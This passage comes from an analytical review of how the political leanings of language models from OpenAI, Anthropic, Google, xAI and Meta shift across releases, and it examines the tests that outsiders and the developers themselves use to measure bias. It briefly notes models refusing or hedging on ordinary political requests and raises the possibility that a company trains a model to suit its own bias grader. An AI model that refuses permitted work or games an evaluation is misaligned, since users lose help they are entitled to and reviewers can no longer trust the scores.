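*Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* compared successive models rather than older and newer releases of the same model. Both models landed in the libertarian-left quadrant over 100 runs without an assigned role. Some of the differences between them were statistically significant under the Brunner-Munzel test, which checks whether values from one group tend to be larger than those from another without assuming that either follows a bell curve. GPT-4 was slightly less left-wing and less libertarian, but the researchers considered the gap negligible.

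They also had both models take the test in four assigned roles, one for each quadrant. Unlike GPT-3.5, GPT-4 moved to the assigned quadrant in all four cases. Over all 500 runs, with and without roles, 97 per cent of GPT-4's answers were a plain "agree" or "disagree", and it used the two "strongly" options less than GPT-3.5 did. Part of its more moderate placement could therefore come from choosing milder answer options.

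Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, extended this comparison to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 and turned it into a general procedure. A researcher following it would

- fix each version by its dated identifier;
- ask for positions on a list of statements, with several prompts;
- test statistically both how far each version is from neutral and how far the versions are from one another;
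- check whether answers to different questionnaires are correlated, for example on politics and personality;
- assign political roles to see how easily instructions move the model.

The first step addresses the problem seen in Kirgis and colleagues' ChatGPT-5 tests. Using several prompts reduces the risk of mistaking a reaction to one wording for a political change. Aksoy and colleagues' case study has 4,000 generated answers. That total would fit the 2024 design applied to four versions, with two questionnaires, five settings (no role and the four political ones) and 100 runs of each combination. If so, a version's default political placement is based on 100 runs.

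Aksoy and colleagues found clear shifts between versions, with the newer ones less left-leaning. The models still had what the researchers call progressive personality profiles and could still imitate other political views on request. RC Trust's *Tracking AI bias as language models evolve* (2026), an announcement from the group's research centre, is more cautious, reporting only that "some newer versions" were somewhat less strongly aligned with certain positions. The difference matters because a steady progression would be fairly good evidence of a trend. If there were no trend, four versions would fall in perfect order from left to right by chance only once in 24 times. It is much more likely that some later versions would be more moderate than some earlier ones by chance.

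Aksoy and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both found a shift to the right, as did *Changing Tunes*, a weekly study of models from three providers, which found a small one. The agreement between the first two provides some support for the finding, because Liu and colleagues compared releases within GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 while Aksoy and colleagues compared different generations. But the two studies aren't fully independent, since both include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The 2024 comparison and the 2026 framework come from largely the same group, so they shouldn't be counted as two separate confirmations.

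### Versions outside the series

Aksoy and colleagues' series has four points, ending with GPT-5.2. It leaves out reasoning models such as o3, which Westwood and colleagues tested. It also omits GPT-4.1 and the original GPT-5, both of which *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) placed on the compass among 33 models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports 30 per cent less bias in GPT-5 than in the company's earlier models, but its measures include charged language and one-sided coverage as well as expressed opinions.

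The series ends before more recent models such as GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The available evidence on them doesn't point to a continued move to the right. On a public tracker cited by the critic in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, GPT-5.6 was the furthest left on both axes and GPT-4o was one of the most moderate models.

The tracker uses a different method from Aksoy and colleagues, so the two sets of scores can't be combined into a single trend. OpenAI's models may have moved right until GPT-5.2 and then back to the left, or the tracker's questions may bring out a preference that the other prompts did not. Running Aksoy and colleagues' prompts on GPT-5.6 would help distinguish these possibilities, if the older snapshots are still available to run alongside it. In May 2023, Fujimoto and Takemoto could no longer access the January version of ChatGPT, so they couldn't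 run that kind of side-by-side comparison.

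## Models from several developers tracked over weeks and releases

*“Turning right”?* and Aksoy et al. both found that newer OpenAI models were less left-leaning than older ones, but neither study included other companies' models. If Claude and Gemini moved right at the same time, the distances between the companies may not have changed. If only OpenAI's models moved, they must have come closer to some competitors or moved away from others. Finding out which happened requires asking several companies' models the same questions over the same period.

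### A small shift to the right, with more hedging

*Changing Tunes* tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks, using 200 questions on 12 topics based on real changes in regulation. The models mostly stayed neutral, but their answers moved slightly to the right overall. The shift was larger for some topics and models, and often coincided with the release of a new version. The models also became less certain and hedged more.

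More hedging could explain the shift, since it moves a left-leaning model's average to the right. The invented figures below compare this with a real change of stance that produces the same average. Each left-wing answer counts as -1 and each right-wing answer as +1.

| 200 answers | Left | Neutral | Right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 45 | 140 | 15 | -0.15 |
| Later, with more hedging | 30 | 160 | 10 | -0.10 |
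| Later, with a change of stance | 40 | 140 | 20 | -0.10 |

With more hedging, the model takes sides less often, but three quarters of its one-sided answers are still left-wing. The number of right-wing answers falls when a model only hedges more and rises when its stance changes, so it can be used to distinguish the two cases. Comparing topics would also help, since more hedging should shift the model's answers to the left on topics where it had leaned right.

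The abstract of *Changing Tunes* doesn't give such counts or the size of either change, so it's unclear whether the rightward shift would remain after accounting for hedging. That depends largely on how the researchers scored cautious answers, because an answer can be hedged and still take a side, as in "The evidence is mixed, but tariffs probably do more harm than good."

The link between shifts and releases is also hard to judge. If each company had released four versions in the 36 weeks, and a shift counted as coinciding with a release when it came in the same week or the week after, about 22 per cent of randomly timed shifts would coincide with one. Newer versions have usually been trained on more recent text. Since the questions came from regulatory changes, that text may cover a rule, or its effects, that were absent from the previous version's training text. The new version's answer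 could then differ for reasons unrelated to its political leaning.

### Switching chatbots or waiting a month

Vasilyev's daily tests can be used to compare changes over time with differences between developers, although his scale runs from harm to benefit rather than left to right. He tested five configurations from three companies: Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. The table shows the average gap between two scores for the same presidential action on the -5 to +5 scale.

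| Scores compared | Average gap | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Same configuration, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 | Mistral, 0.55 |
| Same configuration, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62 | Mistral, about 1.0 |
| Different configurations, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 | The two Opus settings, 0.38 |

Excluding Mistral, whose interface changed, results differed more between models than they did for the same model 25 days apart. But the gaps between models overstate how much the models disagree, because even two identical models would differ by about as much as two runs of one model. The two Opus settings differed by no more than that.

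When two different configurations scored the same action, their scores had opposite signs in 4.3 per cent of pairs and were more than one point apart in 12 per cent. When Gemini scored the same action again on the same day, the sign changed in almost 4 per cent of repeats, which is nearly the rate for an average pair of different configurations.

All five configurations also ranked the administrations alike. Averaged over the configurations, Obama's actions scored 2.65, Biden's 2.04, Trump's first-term actions -0.67 and his second-term actions -2.95. This agreement favours Democratic presidents, but it's weak evidence of a shared left-wing lean. Claude Opus 5 helped to choose the 40 actions, and a different selection could have produced different averages. Low scores may also reflect evidence about an action's effects, and there were no reference answers to check the scores against.

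The study was also small and had a single author. Three of the five configurations were Claude models, which resembled one another more than they resembled Gemini or Mistral. Vasilyev used a single prompt, in English, for the actions and did not test whether naming the administration affected the scores.

The models disagreed most about policies whose effects are hardest to separate from their politics. Scores for the reshaping of the federal judiciary ranged from -5 to +5. The expansion of parole and asylum admissions received positive scores in 54 per cent of answers, negative scores in 29 per cent and zero in the rest.

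### Sudden changes

These studies recorded gradual change, and Cen and colleagues also found several abrupt changes when they tracked 12 models from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 questions, nearly all about the US election, and asked each in 22 forms, for example with "I am a Democrat" in front. They repeated most of them almost every day and collected more than 16 million answers, according to Fortune (2025).

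To compare so many different answers, they turned each one into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each question, they then calculated

d(t) = 1 − cos(e(t), ē),

where e(t) is the embedding of the answer on day t, ē is the average embedding over the whole period, and cos is the cosine similarity. A lasting change in a model's answers usually appears as a step in d.

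The researchers point to step changes on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. Only the last matches a known update. Between 2 and 3 October, OpenAI switched the API name GPT-4o from the May snapshot to the August one, and only GPT-4o's answers changed.

The step on 3 September is stranger, because several Claude and GPT models changed on the same day while Gemini 1.0 Pro did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed even though the researchers queried a dated snapshot, which should have stayed the same. Anthropic and OpenAI could both have adjusted their election safeguards, but the cause could also lie in the software the researchers used to query all the models. They did switch to a different version of Perplexity's model that day. Cen and colleagues could not establish the cause of this step or the one on 24 September.

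The changes in wording were mostly minor. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically declined to predict how men and women would vote, saying accurate predictions were impossible. Afterwards it apologised first and called any such figures speculative. On 25 September, but not the day before, it followed a similar refusal by saying that poorer voters may lean Democratic and richer ones Republican. The addition made its answer slightly more speculative, but not more left-wing or right-wing.

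The distance d, like Vasilyev's drift formula, can't show a political direction. It can also miss a change if a model switches from one set of answers to another halfway through the period, because both sets are then about equally far from the overall average and d stays flat. The study's halfway point was 17 September, so a switch around that date would have been hard to see.

Cen and colleagues queried the models through APIs. In the consumer apps, Vasilyev found three changes that the companies had not clearly announced to users:

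- **Claude Sonnet 5.** Every day, he asked the Claude models when their knowledge ended. Sonnet usually said January 2026, but on six days in September it said August. On those days its comments were about 16 per cent longer, it rated hypothetical reforms as less effective and less contested, and it gave twice as many presidential actions a zero. In the middle of this period, it said January again for one day, and its answers returned to normal. Anthropic may have been running a different model or configuration under the same name.
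- **Mistral.** The company moved its users to a new interface in phases, so two people could have had different versions of the chatbot on the same day. When Vasilyev's account moved on 27 September, the chatbot's confidence in its scores dropped by about one point on a five-point scale and stayed lower for the rest of the month.
- **Claude Opus 5.** The five days of unusually neutral scores affected both effort settings, so the cause was probably something they shared. Opus reported the same knowledge cutoff throughout, and Anthropic's published system prompt did not change. Asking the model about itself, which gave Sonnet's change away, would not have revealed this one.

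Vasilyev chose the five Opus days after seeing the data, which can make an ordinary fluctuation look special, so he also compared all the days before Opus 5.5's release with all the days from the release onwards. Eleven of 12 measures differed significantly, even though the earlier group included four normal days.

Models can also change which subjects they refuse to discuss. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing more text about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing text about abortion medication while Texas legislators were passing a bill on the subject. OpenAI had announced neither change. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) reports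 that the refusals on abortion returned to their usual level a week later.

The timing suggests that OpenAI may have reacted to the news, but it could also be a coincidence. Dai and colleagues used 3,121 texts in 52 categories, or about 60 per category. At the overall refusal rates of 1.2 to 3.9 per cent, an average category would have only one or two refusals per round, so a handful more would look like a large jump. With 52 categories and several systems, some jumps will happen near a relevant event by chance.

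### Equal treatment from one release to the next

Weekly or daily tests cover only the releases that fall within the study. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, with one test run on models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 and on several generations of Claude, Gemini and Grok. The researchers, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, also developed a training method to make models treat both political sides more alike.

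The test has 50 pairs of subjects that play similar roles on the left and the right, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. The model has to describe each subject as good and as bad, in response to five prompts. GPT-5.5 judges the answers in two ways.

For sentiment consistency, it compares the two answers in a pair and rates the difference in treatment as no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. A higher percentage means more equal treatment. GPT-5.5 itself did not treat every pair equally. It criticised Christianity in detail, but when asked to do the same for Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and mostly criticised particular laws and movements.

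The helpfulness consistency score is the average of GPT-5.5's ratings of each answer as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful. Despite its name, the score doesn't compare how a model treats left-wing and right-wing subjects, because each answer is rated separately. If a partly helpful answer counts as half, a model that helps fully with every left-wing subject and refuses every right-wing one scores 50 per cent, the same as a model that helps partly with everything.

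A model can do well on either score without being a good, even-handed assistant. If it hedges or refuses on every subject, it treats them equally but is unhelpful. If it enthusiastically agrees with every prompt, it gets a high helpfulness score, but Phan and colleagues expect it to do badly on sentiment consistency because each answer would be slanted towards its prompt. However, a judge that looks for differences between two answers might accept two equally slanted ones.

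| Model | Sentiment consistency (%) | Helpfulness consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28.1 | 53.5 |
| GPT-5 | 42.6 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.4 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.6 | 24.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 29.8 | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.2 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 72.8 |
| Grok 4 | 26.8 | 74.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4 | 87.6 |
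| Grok 4.3 | 25.2 | 71.5 |

Neither sentiment consistency nor helpfulness rises steadily from one release to the next. OpenAI's models improved on both between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which fits the company's claim that GPT-5 was less biased than its predecessors. But GPT-5.2 was less helpful than GPT-4, and GPT-5.5 recovered only part of the loss. Claude 3 Opus had the highest sentiment consistency of these models and by far the lowest helpfulness, as one would expect from a model that is cautious about everything. Anthropic's later models were more helpful but less consistent, so whether they are an improvement depends on which score matters more.

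These results concern even-handedness, not political placement. The judge records which side a difference favours, but the scores for past releases reflect only the size of the differences. If a model went from favouring the left to favouring the right just as strongly, its score would stay the same.

Small differences between releases may be noise. With only 50 pairs of subjects, the standard error of a sentiment score could be as high as 7 points if a model's answers about the same pair tend to be biased in the same way. The 2.6-point gap in sentiment between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 therefore means little. The 36-point fall in helpfulness from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 is much too large to dismiss as noise.

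The choice of judge matters about as much as the choice of release. GPT-5.5's sentiment consistency was 26.8 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and 41.7 per cent with Claude Opus 4.7, a gap as wide as the range across the four OpenAI models in the table. The model that Phan and colleagues trained came first under all four judges they tried, but the order of the other models changed, although the paper reports that the ranking stayed the same. Among those others, which did not include Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.5 had the highest average of the two scores when it was the judge, DeepSeek when DeepSeek or Gemini was, and Mistral when Claude was. GPT-5.5 judged all the releases in the table, so differences between judges do not explain the rises and falls in their scores.

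The prompt also had a large effect. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39 per cent on helpfulness when asked how good or bad a subject was, and 90 per cent when asked to argue the point. Adding Anthropic's public instructions on political even-handedness raised Claude's sentiment consistency and lowered its helpfulness by about the same amount. A company could therefore shift both scores between releases by changing only the system prompt in its app.

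### Growing closer or moving separately

An average over several companies' models can't show whether the models are growing closer, because that depends on the gaps between them. If all the models in *Changing Tunes* had moved right by the same amount, the gaps would have stayed the same. Some models shifted more than others, so some gaps probably changed, but they could have narrowed or widened.

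More hedging alone would narrow the gaps between models. Suppose one model averages -0.4 and another -0.1. If both replace half of their one-sided answers with neutral ones, without changing the balance of the rest, their averages become -0.2 and -0.05. The gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.15, although neither model has changed which side it favours.

Mistral's scores for presidential actions came closer to those of the other four configurations after the move to the new interface, but this may be partly because its scores became milder. Their average distance from the mean of the other four fell from 0.85 to 0.51 points, while the average size of its scores, ignoring plus and minus signs, fell from 3.20 to 2.50. For the hypothetical reforms, the distance did not change.

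The even-handedness scores seem to show models from four companies converging in helpfulness. In summer 2025, the companies' current models were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, and their helpfulness scores differed by up to 27.8 points. For GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, the largest gap was 12 points. But replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.2 would make it 22 points, so much of the apparent convergence depends on a single release. The largest gap in sentiment consistency hardly changed, from 15.8 to 15.3 points.

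There is better evidence that the companies' models change separately. GPT-4o's answers changed when OpenAI updated it, and Sonnet, Mistral and Opus changed on different dates in September 2026, with different effects. OpenAI's helpfulness score fell by 36 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, while Anthropic's rose by 3.5 points from Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.6. Grok 4.3 gave more conservative answers on abortion than Grok 3, which also looks like a change at one company. A small shift to the right across companies could have occurred at the same time, but only *Changing Tunes* provides evidence of one.

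The models could have changed at different times and still stayed close together if their positions were already similar when tracking began and each moved only a little. The nearly identical rankings of presidents fit this explanation, but they come from three companies and a single month.

Treating each company as having one position at a time can also be misleading. Cen and colleagues asked models which candidate was the most trustworthy, divisive, competent and so on. GPT-4 was among the models that avoided choosing most often and GPT-4o among those that did so least, although OpenAI offered both at the time. A researcher who used GPT-4 to represent OpenAI would have placed the company close to Anthropic, whose Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus also often avoided choosing, while one who used GPT-4o would have placed it far from Anthropic.

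### What researchers can still test

Comparing companies over several years would require old models from each. Phan and colleagues could still test GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus in 2026, but they had only two Google models. Their results also include Grok 3, which xAI no longer offers. As companies withdraw more models, the series will have more gaps, and the early models that remain may not be the ones most people used.

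Open-weight models don't have this problem, because anyone can keep a copy. Fan (2026), in *The Moving Target*, audited 12 versions of open-weight chat models for changes in trustworthiness, excluding closed APIs. A similar audit of political placement could run the oldest and newest models side by side with identical settings. It would reveal little about ChatGPT or Claude, because their developers keep their main models closed.

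Even testing an old model that is still available doesn't show what users saw at the time, because the app's system prompt, filters and search results may have been different. Companies don't reliably announce such changes. Metaxa and Engler point out that no one can later recover the answer a chatbot would have given to a question nobody asked it at the time. They call for permanent monitoring systems that ask chatbots a broad set of questions every day or week. Metaxa helped create the system that detected the refusals on Israel and abortion, and so has an interest in this proposal, but the September changes in three of Vasilyev's chatbots support the argument.

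Monitoring is expensive. Cen and colleagues spent 33,482 dollars on less than four months of queries, on top of 11,300 dollars in credits from OpenAI and Google. At that rate, a full year would cost about 145,000 dollars. They left out the consumer apps, partly because the apps limit usage and would have required new accounts every day to keep earlier chats from affecting the answers.

Researchers can reanalyse saved answers with methods developed since they collected them. Cen and colleagues have published their data and suggest tracking the models' political leanings over time as future work. Someone could therefore still rate the answers from before and after each step in autumn 2024 to find out whether any model moved left or right.

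## Developers' own bias tests and the neutrality they aim for

Developers are better placed than outsiders to measure drift because they can keep their old models, run them next to new ones with identical settings, and check the results against real conversations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all published results of political bias tests in 2025. Each measured how far its models fell short of its own idea of neutrality, and none placed its models on a left-right scale.

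### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics taken from American party platforms and cultural debates. The five prompts on each topic range from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. On immigration, the neutral prompt asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative one describes an invasion and asks why the country doesn't use its military.

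A version of GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. It looked for five things:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes;
- amplifying the political stance in the prompt;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side when the user hasn't asked for that;
- declining a political request without a good reason.

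Because unjustified refusals count as bias, a model can't get a good score by avoiding politics.

OpenAI gives "worst-case" bias scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and says that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30 per cent. GPT-5's score would then be about 0.075 if the comparison is with GPT-4o, or 0.097 if it is with o3. OpenAI released o3 almost a year after GPT-4o, but o3 scored 29 per cent higher, so bias on this measure did not fall steadily with each release.

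The score also doesn't measure whether a model leans left or right. OpenAI's closest evidence on this is that charged liberal prompts made its models less objective than charged conservative prompts did. The models rarely dismissed users' views, so they probably agreed more readily with the liberal prompts than with the conservative ones. Timoneda later found something similar when GPT-5.5 discussed abortion.

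OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, however, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 were political, it could be nearly 10 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges that the low rate partly reflects how rare politically slanted questions are. It excluded answers that rely on web search, where the choice of sources can introduce a slant.

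Edwards (2025) argued in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* that OpenAI frames the work as objectivity but describes something different. The objection seems fair, since several of the five criteria concern how ChatGPT talks to its user. A model could satisfy all five on OpenAI's prompts and still pick the left-wing option whenever a questionnaire forces it to choose.

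### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic wants Claude to be even-handed in depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Since early 2024, it has trained Claude to have a set of written character traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. The system prompt on Claude's website contains similar instructions.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in a pair make the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as an essay for the Democrats' health care policy and one for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the model had helped both sides equally well, acknowledged opposing views, or refused. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score for even-handedness.

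| Model | System prompt | Even-handedness (%) | Acknowledges opposing views (%) | Refuses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97 | Below 31 | Below 9 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96 | 34 | Near 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95 | 46 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94 | 35 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | No | 89 | Below 31 | Below 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66 | 31 | 9 |

Gemini ranked first for even-handedness although fewer than a third of its answers acknowledged an opposing view. Two equally one-sided essays for opposing positions count as equal treatment, so a model can score well without hedging.

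Anthropic says that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness, so Claude may have had an advantage over GPT-5. The ranking also depends on how the test is designed. Phan and colleagues also used opposing pairs, but in their test GPT-5 treated the two sides more equally than Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4 did.

Like OpenAI's score, the percentage does not show which side a model favours. If 95 per cent means that 95 per cent of pairs passed, Claude Opus 4.1 treated the two sides unequally in about 68 pairs. All 68 could have favoured the left, or half could have favoured each side.

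Anthropic has repeated the test on later models, and reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 performed much like its predecessors on bias and integrity. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported an improvement over Opus 4.8, mostly on requests to argue for a position. Opus 4.8 had more often written a fuller essay for one side or added disclaimers to only one side's essay. Opus 5 also refused less often, and on Claude's website it acknowledged opposing views in 75.8 per cent of answers, compared with 59.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Acknowledging opposing views more often could by itself make Opus 5 look more moderate to raters.

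Anthropic tested both models for the same report, so the comparison is sound. Comparing them with Opus 4.1's 46 per cent is riskier, because the company updates the evaluation and its results for older models vary from one report to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes results on a wider group of safety tests, including bias tests, as mixed compared with Mythos 5.

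### Meta's comparison with Grok

Meta was more open about the direction of the bias. In *The Llama 4 herd*, its April 2025 announcement of new models, Meta wrote that all leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics, and it blamed the kinds of training data available on the internet. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Its Latest AI Model Is Less Woke* points out that Meta had not disclosed Llama's training data, so outsiders could not check this explanation against Meta's own models.

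According to Meta, Llama 4 refused less than 2 per cent of prompts on debated topics, down from 7 per cent for Llama 3.3, and less than 1 per cent of its responses were unequal refusals. These results partly overlap, since a model that rarely refuses has few chances to refuse unequally. Meta also reports that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, at a rate "comparable to Grok". The announcement doesn't include any prompts, describe the grader or give the actual rate of strongly leaning answers.

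Grok is an odd benchmark for neutrality. In Westwood and colleagues' study, which came out the following month, Americans rated xAI's models the second most left-slanted, so matching Grok could have meant matching another left-leaning model.

Löhr and colleagues' questionnaire gave Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 the same economic score, far to the left. This is compatible with Meta's result, because Llama 4 may take a strong stance half as often as Llama 3.3 in free text and still favour the same side when it has to choose an answer.

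Anthropic's results are harder to reconcile with Meta's claim of balance, because they rank Llama 4 last on both even-handedness and refusals. However, Anthropic used different prompts from Meta, including requests for persuasive essays and jokes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 also graded the answers to 250 prompts. GPT-5's grades differed most from Claude's on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

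### The federal definition of neutrality

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), signed in July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers followed two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

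The neutrality principle forbids developers only from intentionally encoding partisan judgements, so a lean that a model picked up by accident from its training text would not clearly violate it. Even intentional judgements are acceptable if the user prompts them or can readily find out about them. Vendors can therefore comply by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or evaluations.

In December 2025, the White House budget office issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a system card, user guides and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for bias test results, such as those from pairs of prompts on political topics. The guidance sets no pass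 mark and names no benchmark. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the government's purchasing, then drafted a contract clause. The March 2026 draft again treated DEI as an ideological dogma, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). It would have let the government suspend a system and charge a contractor for removing it. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that the March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply with the two principles, while the revised June draft required them to ensure compliance. The revision was still a proposal, with comments due by 3 August, and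 it exempted models embedded in common commercial products, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* explains.

### Could an official target draw developers together?

Having the same customer with the same requirements could make models more alike, though probably more in some respects than others. If agencies routinely ask for results on paired prompts, developers will have a reason to treat both sides of each pair equally, but less reason to change how a model answers an open question about rent control. Companies might also make their models more cautious, which would narrow the gaps in average placement.

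The truth-seeking principle could work against political moderation. On climate change, for example, an accurate answer will often sound more like one party's position than the other's.

The timing makes it unlikely that the order caused the improvements the companies reported in 2025. Meta announced its goal more than three months before the order. Anthropic had been training Claude towards political neutrality since early 2024 and publishing bias assessments since February 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks after Trump signed the order, too soon for the order to have had much effect on the model's training.

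However, political pressure began before the order and may have influenced these decisions. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) reports that experts saw Meta's effort as an appeal to the right's campaign against "woke" AI. Fortune (2025) also placed Anthropic's November post in the context of the administration's campaign. Such influence is plausible, particularly on the companies' decisions to publicise their results, but this coverage isn't evidence that any model changed.

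Federal contracts are also a doubtful explanation for Claude's later improvement. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) reports that GSA had removed Anthropic from its contract programmes by March 2026, after a separate dispute with the Department of War over how the government could use Anthropic's models. Anthropic may have hoped to return, but it had little to gain from following GSA's rules when Opus 5 became more even-handed.

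There is no good evidence so far that the order has changed any model's political leaning. GPT-5.5, released after the guidance, still gave only the left's arguments in most of its answers to the *Washington Post*. A better test would give the same prompts to versions from before and after December 2025 and include developers that don't sell to the American government, such as DeepSeek. If only the models from government suppliers shifted, the rules would be a more likely cause. However, a company could satisfy an agency with a special system prompt and leave its consumer chatbot unchanged.

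### Even-handed and left-leaning at once

A chatbot can be highly even-handed by Anthropic's test and still lean left. For example, it might write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax, but when a user asks whether the country should have one, set out both sides and recommend the tax. The essays would pass the test, but most raters would see the recommendation as left-leaning.

One argument for Anthropic's paired prompts is that people often use chatbots for tasks such as writing essays. A conservative student who gets a worse essay than a liberal student does has a real complaint, whatever the model would choose on the Political Compass Test. With paired prompts, developers also don't have to decide where the political centre is, because the test only compares two answers. Nor do they have to treat a well-supported factual claim as biased because one party likes it.

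Tests of the default answer are also useful because many users ask a question once, without naming a side, and never see what the chatbot would have written for the opposing view. A slight preference in that answer could reach millions of people. When members of the public rate the answers, as they did for Westwood and colleagues, the developer also can't rule out bias by how it defines neutrality. Answers that a company's staff or model rates as neutral may not look neutral to the people using the chatbot.

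### Companies grading themselves

A company that tests its own model chooses the prompts, the definition of bias, the settings and the grader, and it can train the model towards the same definition. OpenAI says it built its evaluation both to test and to train its models. A falling bias score may then reflect training to suit the grader, without indicating how the model would do on someone else's questions.

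Using the company's own model as the judge adds to the concern, because Claude learned Anthropic's idea of even-handedness in training and then graded other models by it. As a check, Anthropic compared Claude's verdicts with GPT-5's and found that they agreed on 92 per cent of pairs. But most pairs pass, so the two models would often agree by chance. Two judges who each passed 90 per cent of pairs at random would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). On that assumption, the agreement between Claude and GPT-5 was a little over halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

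Anthropic also reports a correlation of 0.86 between the two judges' even-handedness scores. If it calculated this across the six models, Llama 4 would have had a large influence, since its low score accounts for almost 80 per cent of the variance in Claude's ratings. The correlation could then be high even if the judges agreed that Llama was worst but disagreed about the order of the other five.

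To its credit, Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, reported slightly higher scores for two competitors than for Claude, and publicly corrected an error in one of its figures. OpenAI published sample prompts and a simplified version of its grader's instructions. According to OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design*, the company has also held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. These sessions can reveal problems its staff overlooked, but they don't let outsiders verify the 30 per cent improvement.

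Outside researchers can already run Anthropic's prompts on other companies' models, have human judges rate the answers, and record which side each unequal pair of answers favours.

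## Political content of the training data as a shared cause

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models separately, but probably on much of the same text. Developers that need trillions of words turn to the public web, and many open text collections start from the same web archive, Common Crawl. If that text leans left on average, models trained to predict it could all lean left without any company intending it. Meta gave roughly this explanation when it announced Llama 4.

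If the political content of training data explains the shared lean, base models, which have had no post-training, should already lean left. Text collections that different groups assembled should have a similar political slant. A model should lean furthest on the issues where its training text leans furthest. The large companies don't disclose their data, so researchers have to test these predictions on open models.

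### Counting left-wing and right-wing documents

The most thorough test is *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* by Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025, revised 2026). They chose OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, Falcon 2 from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI because their training collections are public and overlap as little as possible. The collections may still share some web pages, since all of them draw on Common Crawl.

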